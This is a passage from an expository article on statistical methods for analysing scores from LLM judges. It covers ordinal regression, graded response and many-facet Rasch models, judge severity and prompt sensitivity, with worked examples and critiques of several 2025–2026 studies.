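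Predicted probabilities avoid this problem. For the unequal-spread fit, an evaluator could report that model A gets a 5 on 38% of responses and model B on 20%, while A gets a 1 on 11% and B on 2%. A full report would add an interval to each figure and give the cutpoints and effects in an appendix. Syiem and Velloso also recommend stating the assumptions, describing any checks and plotting the raw distribution of scores.

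To predict scores across all prompts with a mixed model, the evaluator must average the predictions over prompts. Setting the prompt effect to zero gives the prediction for a typical prompt, which can be quite different from that average. Suppose a probit regression puts the evaluated model's latent location on a typical prompt 1 unit below the last cutpoint. Its chance of a 5 on that prompt is 16%. If prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1.37, as people did in the exercise study, its chance of a 5 across all prompts is 28%.

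Evaluators may also want to know whether a difference is too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest setting a region of practical equivalence around zero, such as −0.18 to 0.18 in log odds. If the whole interval for an effect falls inside the region, the analyst treats the effect as negligible. This test can mislead when the statistical model fits badly. For example, the proportional odds estimate for models A and B is 0.18, at the edge of the region, yet their scores are distributed very differently. A region defined in percentage points for each score would show this difference.

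### Unused scores and long scales

LLM judges often leave some scores unused, and ordinal models need some ratings in a category to locate its cutpoints. In the exercise study, three of the 11 scores on the 0-to-10 scale, including 0 and 1, never occurred, so the fit had seven cutpoints instead of ten. This does little harm to comparisons between groups, but the fitted model can't predict the missing scores.

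When a score is rare, an analyst can merge it with an adjacent score. If the cumulative model is correct, merging loses only some precision and doesn't change the meaning of the effects. The analyst should merge the same categories for every model under comparison and report the original counts.

A scale from 0 to 100 could need 100 cutpoints. Syiem and Velloso warn that the fitting procedure may fail with so many categories, and suggest rank methods or beta regression, which models a score as a proportion between 0 and 1. But beta regression uses the numerical distances between scores, so it doesn't resolve doubts about whether the steps between them are equal. LLM judges often need fewer cutpoints because they favor round numbers. A judge that uses 15 distinct values needs only 14. For judges that use many more values, grouping the scores into bands chosen in advance is a reasonable compromise.

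### Small samples and priors

With little data, maximum likelihood can produce unstable or infinite estimates. For example, if one model never receives a 1, its effect on the cutpoint between 1 and 2 has no finite estimate. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by combining the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible beforehand.

HiBayES, which is also the name of the UK institute's software, uses Bayesian mixed models with partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward the average of related groups, most strongly when the group has few observations. Luettgau and colleagues say this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 observations per group. Their worked examples are pass-or-fail tasks, which have only one cutpoint. Ordinal ratings with more categories have more cutpoints to estimate, so they may need more data.

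*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with simple confidence intervals and two bootstraps. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data could produce false differences between models. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups avoided this error, but its estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the Bayesian estimates. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse. On one coding benchmark, the variance due to the agent software had a median estimate of 0.19 but a mean of 0.27, because much larger values remained possible, which a single best estimate would not show.

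HiBayES's rule for declaring two models equivalent is less convincing. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely within the other's. A model that passes 3 of 10 tasks has an interval from roughly 10% to 60%, which would contain the interval of a model that passes 500 of 1,000. The rule would call these models equivalent even though the data are too sparse to distinguish 30% from 50%. It would be better to test whether the difference between the models falls within a region of practical equivalence.

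In Bayesian analyses, priors can also influence the cutpoints. Syiem and Velloso mention a default prior that makes every score equally likely before seeing the data. For a five-point scale in a probit model, this centers the cutpoints at −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. The choice of prior hardly matters with 1,000 ratings, but it can matter with 30 ratings from a judge that rarely gives a 1 or 2.

*Skewed Score* uses priors under which neighboring cutpoints are likely to be about 0.6 to 1.4 apart and can't be closer than 0.3. These priors suit a grader who uses the whole scale. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only 3.5 and 7.5 to the 15 bar-exam answers, and fitting those scores would require the cutpoints around the unused scores to be nearly equal, which the priors rule out. Analysts can catch such mismatches before fitting by simulating scores from the priors and checking whether they resemble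 scores the judge might give.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, questions whether small evaluations need this machinery, noting that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples. Arawjo offers software that automatically chooses simpler methods, including rank tests, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Simplicity is an advantage for someone comparing two prompts on 30 examples, but the software includes the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which fails the relabeling test. Arawjo's stronger warning, that no test on raw judge scores can be trusted without a correction for the judge's errors, applies to ordinal regression too.

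A small reanalysis by Syiem and Velloso shows that the results of an ordinal model can also be overinterpreted. In the virtual reality study, 102 people learned a puzzle in one of four ways and answered nine questions about workload. The original analyses of variance found no significant differences. The ordinal models found two, one for physical demand (p = 0.019) and one for stress (p = 0.037). But nine questions with three comparisons each make 27 tests, and chance would produce one or two significant results. A rank test on physical demand also found no significant difference. The methods can disagree, but this example is weak evidence that the ordinal model was right.

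### Is this just a different assumption?

Critics can reply that ordinal regression replaces one unprovable assumption, that the steps between ratings are equal, with another, that the ratings reflect a latent quantity with a particular distribution. Syiem and Velloso partly agree. They advise researchers who don't believe in such a quantity to consider other methods, and their worked examples assume equal spread and proportional odds for simplicity.

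The objection is correct about latent means, as the reversal of A and B shows. It is much weaker against predicted probabilities, which analysts can compare with the ratings. Comparing means doesn't predict how often each score will occur, so it offers no similar check. The check is limited, however, because two models rated on a five-point scale provide only eight independent shares, and the unequal-spread model uses six parameters to fit them. On a three-point scale, it would use four parameters for four shares and fit almost any data perfectly, so the ratings could not test the assumed distribution.

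When two models share the same cutpoints and latent spread, ordinal regression gives the same winner as comparing their average scores. The two methods can disagree if the spreads differ enough, but the latent ranking then depends on the assumed shape of the latent distribution. For ranking two models with no other variables, the cut-off table is therefore as informative as the regression and easier to read.

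Ordinal regression is more valuable when prompts, judges or lengths vary, when samples are small enough for its extra power to matter, or when an apparent interaction may come from scores bunching at one end of the scale. In those cases, an analyst can refit the model with skewed latent distributions and check which conclusions still hold. A's spread was 1.9 to 2.0 times B's in all three fits, but its lead over B ranged from 0.03 to 0.47.

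## Graded response models

The ordinal regressions in the previous section mostly estimated one location on the latent scale for each language model. An item response model estimates a location for every response and separates it from the properties of the question, prompt or judge used to obtain the rating.

### From exam questions to judging prompts

Item response models were developed for exams. A student who gets 60% on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 50% on a hard exam, because the percentage depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty. The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, estimates the two separately. If a student has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / [1 + exp(b − θ)], which is one half when θ = b. Other models add discrimination, which measures how sharply a question separates strong students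 from weak ones.

To study LLM judges, Choi and colleagues treat each rated response as a student, its quality as the student's ability, and each version of the judging prompt as an exam question. Rating every response with four wordings of a prompt is then like giving every student the same four-question exam.

Judges give graded scores instead of right or wrong answers, so Choi and colleagues used the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969:

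P(score ≥ k) = 1 / {1 + exp[−α(θ − β_k)]}

Here θ is the latent quality of the response, α is the discrimination of the prompt version, and β_k is the cutpoint at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more. A five-point scale has four cutpoints, β₂ to β₅. With α fixed at 1, this is the cumulative logit model from the previous section. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) derives it in the same way, from cutpoints on a latent variable.

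The following invented prompt versions all rate a response with a quality of 0.5 (percentages are rounded):

| Prompt version | α | Cutpoints | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 64% | 18% |
| Blunt | 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 8% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| Strict | 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1% | 17% | 64% | 17% | 1% |

The response lies between the cutpoints for 4 and 5, so the sharp version usually gives it a 4. The blunt version has the same cutpoints but so much random error that its most likely score is a 5. The strict version is as precise as the sharp one but usually scores the response one point lower. If quality rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the chance of a 4 or more rises from 18% to 82% for the sharp version, but only from 38% to 62% for the blunt one.

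### Seven judges and four wordings

Choi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models, all at temperature 0. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a better guide to the method than to current judges.

| Benchmark | What the judges rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Four qualities of news summaries | 5 points |
| TopicalChat | Five qualities of replies in a conversation | 3 points for three, yes or no for two |
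| HelpSteer-2 | Five qualities of chatbot responses | 5 points |
| VIEScore | Two qualities of AI-generated or edited images, in three tasks | 0 to 10 |

Each judging prompt had four versions: the original, one with typos in up to five words (such as "SJON" for "JSON"), one with up to three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms (such as "assess" for "evaluate"). These changes don't alter the task, so they shouldn't alter a good judge's ratings. Choi and colleagues treat a prompt with larger changes, such as a reordered rubric, as a new prompt that needs its own test.

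For each judge and each quality, they fitted the four versions together. Each response had a single θ across the four versions, and each version had its own discrimination and cutpoints. The Bayesian fit produced 4,000 plausible values for each θ, and the spread of those values measured the uncertainty in the estimate.

θ is the quality of a response as one judge perceives it, although Choi and colleagues call it "genuine quality". If a judge overrates long responses under all four wordings, the model cannot separate this bias from quality.

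### Prompt consistency and marginal reliability

Two of Choi and colleagues' four measures need no human ratings. To calculate the first, prompt consistency (C_V), they group the responses by score under each of four versions of the prompt, find the variance of the θ values in each group, and average the variances over the scores. C_V is the standard deviation of the four versions' averages divided by their mean. If the averages have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.03, C_V is 0.10, the highest value Choi and colleagues accept.

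This measure can miss a change in strictness. If the version with typos lowers every score by one point, the same responses still share a score, so C_V is 0. The fitted cutpoints would reveal the change, so analysts should examine them too.

The second measure, marginal reliability (ρ), compares the differences between responses with the uncertainty about each one:

ρ = variance of the estimated θ values / (that variance + average variance of the error in θ)

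Choi and colleagues require at least 0.7, which means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between responses and 30% reflects error.

No judge met both limits on every quality. These four results show how the measures can come apart:

| Judge and task | C_V | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance of summaries | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, factual consistency of summaries | 0.92 | 0.88 |
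| Gemini 2.5 Flash, complexity of chatbot responses | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The second and third judges separate responses precisely but are sensitive to wording, while the fourth is steady across wordings but imprecise. Image ratings were the most extreme case, with ρ between 0.80 and 0.96 and C_V between 0.16 and 1.32. Choi and colleagues conclude that image judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed. That is plausible, but ρ is estimated from all four prompt versions together, so it doesn't show how reliable the ratings are under any single prompt.

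More detailed definitions, together with written reasoning, often made judges less sensitive to wording. With both, GPT-4o's C_V for the naturalness of replies was only 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini's was higher (0.47) than without them.

### Three, five or seven points

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of scale points for the three TopicalChat qualities that originally had three. Averaged over the seven judges and three qualities, ρ was 0.80 with three points and 0.93 with either five or seven. C_V did not change consistently. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, going from five points to seven lowered it from 0.20 to 0.08 for naturalness but raised it from 0.20 to 0.49 for coherence.

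Some increase in ρ is expected, because a five-point rating can carry more information than a three-point one. But the comparison may exaggerate the increase. The published three-point prompt specifies scores from 1 to 5 in its instructions and from 1 to 3 in its output format, so part of the improvement could come from removing this contradiction. The test also doesn't show whether ratings on the longer scales agree better with human ratings. It supports using five points instead of three when fine distinctions matter, but gives little reason to use seven.

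### Scores that never occur

As in ordinal regression, if a judge never gives a 1, the cutpoint between 1 and 2 has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Padgett, Morgan and Lomas (2023), in *Regularizing threshold priors with sparse response patterns in Bayesian factor analysis*, explain that dropping the unused category often does little harm within one group. But if groups then have different numbers of cutpoints, an analyst can't test whether their cutpoints are equal.

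Choi and colleagues describe two judges. Judge A uses all five scores and has four cutpoints, while judge B uses only 3, 4 and 5 and has two. B's ratings don't show how bad a response would have to be to get a 2.

A Bayesian prior can keep the missing cutpoints finite. Padgett and colleagues recommend putting the prior on the probability of each score, because priors on cutpoints can go wrong without the analyst noticing. In their example, an analyst wants priors centered at −2.00, −0.25 and 1.75, but some software builds ordered cutpoints in a way that centers them at about −2.00, −1.20 and 4.50. Even with a well-chosen prior, B's lowest cutpoint would mostly reflect the analyst's expectations, because the evidence for it is still missing.

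We can also merge A's scores of 1, 2 and 3 and compare the two cutpoints that both judges have. According to *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020), the graded response model still holds after this merging, because each cutpoint defines its own two-way split. Models based on neighboring categories lack this advantage. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) notes that merging categories changes all the parameters of one such model, the partial credit model, which may then no longer hold.

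Unused scores can also distort C_V. The published formula divides the summed variances by one less than the number of scores used. If three versions of a prompt use two scores and the fourth uses three, C_V exceeds 0.10 even when the variance within every score is the same.

### What comparing latent quality assumes

Choi and colleagues deal with unused scores by comparing judges on θ instead of cutpoints. Every response has a θ, whichever scores the judge uses. But θ can't restore distinctions the judge didn't make. If judge B gives two responses a 3 under all four wordings, both responses get the same θ, even if judge A gives one a 1 and the other a 3.

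The scale of θ is also not fully shared. Doubling every θ and cutpoint while halving every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings alone can't determine the units. Choi and colleagues set them with a prior that gives θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 1 therefore means roughly one standard deviation above the average response in the set, based on that judge's ratings. This is enough for comparing the order of responses, but it removes differences in overall leniency, so a judge that always scores one point above people would have the same θ values as they do.

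This affects both of their measures of human alignment. The discrimination breadth ratio is the judge's gap divided by the human gap, where the gap is the median θ of responses with the highest score used minus the median θ of those with the lowest. Choi and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as similar sensitivity and a higher ratio as insensitivity in the judge. Almost all their ratios were above 1, and the highest was 4.40, for image quality.

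The ratio can be high just because the judge rarely uses the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge and a group of people rank the responses in the same order, and θ follows a normal distribution. If the judge gives the top score to 5% of responses and the bottom score to another 5%, while people give each of those scores to 30%, the ratio is about 1.9. The judge's extreme scores are rarer, so the responses that receive them are further apart on θ.

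The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the judge's θ values would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. It compares the two distributions without matching individual responses, so a judge that reversed the human ranking could have a distance of 0 if the human distribution were symmetric. Choi and colleagues found the closest distributions for the coherence of chatbot responses (distances of 0.15 to 0.29), where the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.24 to 0.39. For the factual consistency of summaries, the distances were larger (0.26 to 0.57), but so were the correlations (0.55 to 0.75). An ordinary rank correlation is therefore a better first check of whether a judge agrees with people about which responses are better.

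The image ratings show why such a check is necessary. Their marginal reliability was at least 0.80, but their correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. The judges' ratings were precise, but they apparently measured something other than what people meant by image quality.

### Is it the judge or the responses?

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability figure may depend more on the responses than on the judge. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist and a known correct verdict for every item. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them, and 180 of its outputs were usable. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same as one that was wrong on 4.72% of items.

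The near-match is partly a coincidence, since scattered errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence, because they held the error rate at 4.72% and KR-20 still ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

Marginal reliability has the same weakness. Suppose the estimated quality of a set of responses has a variance of 1 and the error variance is 0.25, which makes ρ 0.80. If the same judge rates a more uniform set with a variance of 0.25 and the error stays the same, ρ falls to 0.50. Fixing the standard deviation of θ at 1 doesn't solve this, because the error is then larger in the new unit. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues interpreting a ρ below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge.

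The objection is convincing against a fixed limit. All seven judges had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53 when they rated whether replies were understandable. Yet their answers hardly changed between wordings, and McDonald's ω, another measure of consistency, was between 0.90 and 0.98. The low ρ values are more likely to come from the yes-or-no scale and a lack of variety among the replies than from all seven judges being incapable.

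Comparisons between judges on the same responses are safer. When both judges rated the factual consistency of the same summaries, ρ was 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.91 for GPT-4o. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate, because repeating the same kind of error can make a judge look more reliable.

The objection leaves prompt consistency largely intact, because Zhu accepts that varying the prompt isolates something about the judge. The problem with prompt consistency is that it is estimated from few wordings. In Zhu's simulations with three wordings, the estimated variance due to wording had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the true variance of 0.175. Choi and colleagues used four wordings, and their bootstrap standard errors of about 0.01 or less don't measure how much C_V would change with other typos or synonyms.

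### Several judges in one model

Different judges can also take the place of the exam questions. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits a graded response model to several judges at once, with one shared latent quality per response. The model then treats a bias that only one judge has mostly as error, but still counts a bias that all the judges share as quality. Discrimination measures each judge's reliability, and judges with low discrimination get little weight. A lenient judge has low cutpoints, so its 4 may count for no more than another judge's 3.

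Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a pool of ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings. Adding the parts of the model one at a time shows which of them help:

| Rank correlation with people | SummEval | TopicalChat | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Separate cutpoints for each judge | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| Discrimination added | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
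| Correlations between qualities added | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

The full model beat the plain average in at least 95% of panels on every benchmark, but most of the gain came from weighting the judges. Separate cutpoints, which treat the scores as ordinal, added at most 0.008 to the correlation here and 0.009 on samples of 50 responses. Averaging the scores after dropping the judge that agreed least with the others gave correlations of 0.562, 0.710 and 0.437. This is good evidence that differences between judges matter more than unequal steps between scores when a panel is used to rank responses.

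### What a good overall fit can hide

An item response model can also treat the judges as the test takers. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models grade answers to school science questions that experts had already labeled. They then estimated an ability for each grader and a grading difficulty for each answer. Models with similar overall results sometimes differed greatly on the harder answers. On the hardest fifth of one dataset, OpenChat-3.5 was right 15.9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. As answers got harder, a growing share of the errors were "partially correct" labels, a form of compression toward the middle of the scale. Accuracy on hard answers is low partly by definition, because an answer counts as hard when these same models grade it incorrectly.

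*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examined whether people and models find the same texts hard to judge. It fitted one many-facet Rasch model (explained in the next section) to eight people's ratings of 1,600 SummEval summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open models. Both fits looked good overall, and the reliability of the summary estimates was 0.86 for people and 0.95 for the models.

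The study then measured residual hardness, the average gap between the scores a summary received and the scores the fitted model expected. If the model expects scores of 4, 3.5 and 3 from three judges and they give 5, 2 and 3, the gaps are 1, 1.5 and 0, and the residual hardness is 0.83. People and LLMs agreed moderately about quality, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly agreed about which summaries were hard to rate (0.09). When the study used only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

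The largest difference was in factual consistency. If "hard" means above each group's median difficulty, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for LLMs and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The study suggests that checking a summary's facts against its source is especially hard for LLM judges.

The gap may also arise because the fitted model gives each summary a single latent quality that covers coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A fluent summary with a false claim deserves a high score for fluency and a low one for consistency, but under the model its scores should rise or fall together. If every judge correctly gave it a 1 for consistency, the summary would look hard to judge. Giving each criterion its own latent scale, as Ahn does, would show how much of the gap remains.

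## Many-facet Rasch models and judge severity

Two judges can agree about which responses are better and still give them different scores, because one judge is stricter. A many-facet Rasch model estimates this strictness, or severity, as a number for each judge. John Linacre set out the approach in 1989, and language examiners adopted it because lenient raters give higher marks. Without a correction, which rater an examinee happens to get can affect the result, according to the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009).

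### A strict judge and a lenient one

The facets are the things that affect a score, usually the response, the item (the question the judge answers about it) and the judge. For each step of the scale, the model compares the chance of score k with the chance of the score just below it:

ln[P(score = k) / P(score = k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the judge's severity and τ_k is the cutpoint for the step from k − 1 to k. All four are in logits, the units of log odds. An item is difficult if high scores on it are rare. For example, accuracy might be more difficult than fluency.

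Suppose a response has a quality of 1.5, the item has a difficulty of 0.5, and the cutpoints are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A lenient judge has a severity of −1 and a strict one has a severity of 1. For the step from 4 to 5, the lenient judge's log odds are 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a 5 is 1.65 times as likely as a 4. The strict judge's log odds are −1.5, so a 5 is only 0.22 times as likely. Repeating this for every step gives the full set of probabilities:

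| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% | 4.48 |
| Strict | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |

The same response most often gets a 5 from the lenient judge and a 3 from the severe one. The judges are 2 logits apart on every response, but the gap between their mean scores varies. It is 1.48 points for this response but only 0.44 for a response with a quality of 3.5, where the means are 4.92 and 4.48, because the lenient judge cannot score above 5. Subtracting a fixed number of points from the lenient judge's scores would therefore correct some of them too much and others too little.

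### Neighboring scores

The graded response model in the previous section is cumulative, so each cutpoint separates scores of k or higher from all lower scores. In a many-facet Rasch model, τ_k relates only to the neighboring scores k − 1 and k. When item difficulty and judge severity are both zero, τ_k is the quality at which these two scores are equally likely.

Cumulative cutpoints are always in order, because a score of at least 3 can't be more likely than a score of at least 2. Cutpoints between neighboring scores can be out of order, as Linacre explains in *Category, Step and Threshold*. Readers therefore need to know which kind a paper reports. Katoch and colleagues describe theirs as cumulative, although their formula compares neighboring scores.

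### Making the data fit the model

Rasch models have no discrimination parameter, so they assume every judge separates good responses from bad ones equally sharply. Under this assumption, a response's total score contains all the information the model needs to estimate its quality. If every judge rates every response on every item, ranking responses by estimated quality gives the same order as ranking them by average score.

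Rasch analysts treat a poor fit as evidence of a problem with a judge, an item or the assumption that all the items measure one quality, whereas most statisticians would add to the model. Rasch analysts keep the model as it is because, when the data fit it, a judge's estimated severity doesn't depend on which responses the judge rated. The Council of Europe guide notes that models with a discrimination term lack this property.

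The usual check is a mean-square fit statistic, which compares how far scores fall from their predicted values with the deviation expected under the model. A value of 1 is ideal, and analysts conventionally accept values from 0.5 to 1.5. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, excluding raters outside that range barely changed the main results.

Insisting on the simpler model for panels of LLM judges rules out the weighting by discrimination that helped most in Ahn's experiments.

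### Why judges must share material

Suppose one judge rates only model A's responses and another rates only model B's. If A's scores are higher, either A is better or its judge is more lenient. Adding one logit to A's quality and one to its judge's severity leaves every probability unchanged, so more ratings of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations. Giving A and B the same prompts doesn't help, because each judge still rates only one model.

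Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page in the manual for the Rasch software Facets, describes several remedies. The evaluator can have both judges rate some of the same material, or fix certain values as equal. If the evaluator assigned material to the judges at random, it's also reasonable to assume that both groups of material have the same average quality.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* fitted a many-facet model to 142,030 marks from a British medical examination. The full data connected all the examiners, but the marks from one pair of sittings split into 19 unconnected groups.

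A small set of responses scored by every rater can be enough to link the raters. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all the raters in a session of a spoken English test scored the same six benchmark recordings, which allowed the researchers to place every rater and examinee on one scale. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend a common set for all raters when most examinees receive only one rating. Evaluators can have LLM judges rate a common set cheaply, and can often afford to have every judge rate every response.

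### Nine LLMs rate hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items. The items range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. The dataset's makers had already used Rasch models to build a scale from the human ratings. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated 5,990 of the comments on the same items. Here, θ is how hateful a comment is, and a severe judge is less likely than others to call a given comment hateful.

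When Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from the LLMs' ratings alone, the two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916). The items at the mild end were also similarly spaced. But dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further up the LLM scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before the LLMs rated it as showing them.

One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and LLMs agreed that it called for violence, but 75% of people said it called for mass killing, compared with only 11% of LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol chose this example from the largest disagreements and suggest that LLMs read the severe items more literally than people do.

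The correlation of 0.916 doesn't cover every distinction in the original answers. Before comparing the scales, Sachdeva and Boudol merged the LLMs' answer options the same way the dataset's makers had merged the human ones, which left half of the items with only two options.

On the human scale, all nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, meaning they were more likely to judge a comment hateful. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index).

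However, a single severity value hides a lot of variation. For 30 of the 90 combinations of LLM and item, the ratings differed significantly from what the LLM's overall severity predicted. All nine LLMs were more likely than predicted to say yes to the item that asks directly about hate speech and to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions also made most of the LLMs more severe, significantly so for four of them.

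### What a disordered cutpoint means

Sachdeva and Boudol also examined the LLMs' answers before any merging. The cutpoints were in order for items such as sentiment and respect, but those for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order. Yet on a separate set of 70 comments, the LLMs agreed well with each other about violence (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.76) and dehumanization (0.72), though less about genocide (0.55).

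A disordered cutpoint might suggest that the LLMs treat "agree" as stronger than "strongly agree", but it usually means that one of the answers is rare. Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds* gives an example with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Imagine 1,000 people at the same point on the latent scale, of whom 500 score 0 and 500 score higher. The cutpoints, measured from that point, depend on how the other 500 divide:

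| Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Cutpoint from 0 to 1 | Cutpoint from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 10 | ln(500/490) = 0.0 | ln(490/10) = 3.9 |
| 500 | 10 | 490 | ln(500/10) = 3.9 | ln(10/490) = −3.9 |

The cutpoints in the second row are in the wrong order, although the data fit the model perfectly.

*Category Disordering vs. Threshold Disordering* (Linacre, 1999) compares disordered levels with disordered cutpoints on a seven-level scale of how well patients function. Swapping the numbers of the two lowest levels put the levels in the wrong order but left the cutpoints in order. Removing half of the ratings at level 2 disordered the cutpoints, although the levels still had the right meanings. The average latent value of the material at each score is a better check for mislabeled levels than the order of the cutpoints, and it should rise from one score to the next.

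Researchers disagree about how seriously to take disordered cutpoints. David Andrich, who developed one of the main Rasch models for ratings, argues that the disorder shows the scores don't work as increasing levels. Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, reply that if the data fit the model, the scores are in order even when the cutpoints aren't. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* reports that some analysts merge disordered categories and others don't. It adds that disorder can also arise when answers to different items depend on each other or when the items measure more than one thing.

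Sachdeva and Boudol interpret the disordered cutpoints as a sign of a badly calibrated scale. A simpler explanation is that the LLMs rarely chose the middle answers for violence and genocide, because few comments only partly call for a mass killing. That would also explain how LLMs could agree well on an item with disordered cutpoints. Dependence between answers may have contributed too, because each LLM answered all ten items in a single reply.

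Merging a rare score with a neighbor can remove the disorder. In the second row of the table, combining the scores of 1 and 2 leaves 500 people on each side of a single cutpoint. Merging loses the distinction between the combined scores, and in this kind of model it also changes the other estimates. The Winsteps guidance is to merge scores that are rare or whose average latent values are out of order. But in a behavioral evaluation, a rare score may be the first sign of a problem, so disordered cutpoints alone are a poor reason to merge.

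### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether LLM judges differ in severity when grading student essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and main tests. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. Each judge scored each essay three times.

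The Portuguese essays have scores from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53), and the correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change its correlation, so correlation doesn't measure severity.

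Trained human raters differ much less. On the English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient LLMs differed by 15–33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the LLMs' averages was still 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the two raters' averages.

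As in the hate speech study, the judges' severity depended on the circumstances. Rewording the rubric mostly preserved their order of severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. In two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on better essays, and in another they were harsher on worse ones.

The ratings also fit the Rasch model poorly. The fit statistics ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores were more predictable than they would be under the model. This may be because each judge scored five aspects of an essay in one reply, and a general impression influenced all five scores. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description of the data and checks every conclusion about severity against raw averages. A strict Rasch analyst would not accept the model's estimates as measurements, but the 219-point difference doesn't depend on the model.

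Severity also changed between versions of a judge:

| Old and new judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that agreement would stay the same during such shifts, so that the usual checks would miss them.

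### Does correcting for severity reorder the judges?

An evaluator might choose the judge that agrees best with people, so Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change that choice. Sunkavalli used half of the Portuguese essays to estimate how far each judge scored above or below humans on each of the five aspects, subtracted those differences from the judge's scores on the other half, and compared the judges' ranking before and after the correction. The ranking used weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that severity can affect, so the correction could have changed it.

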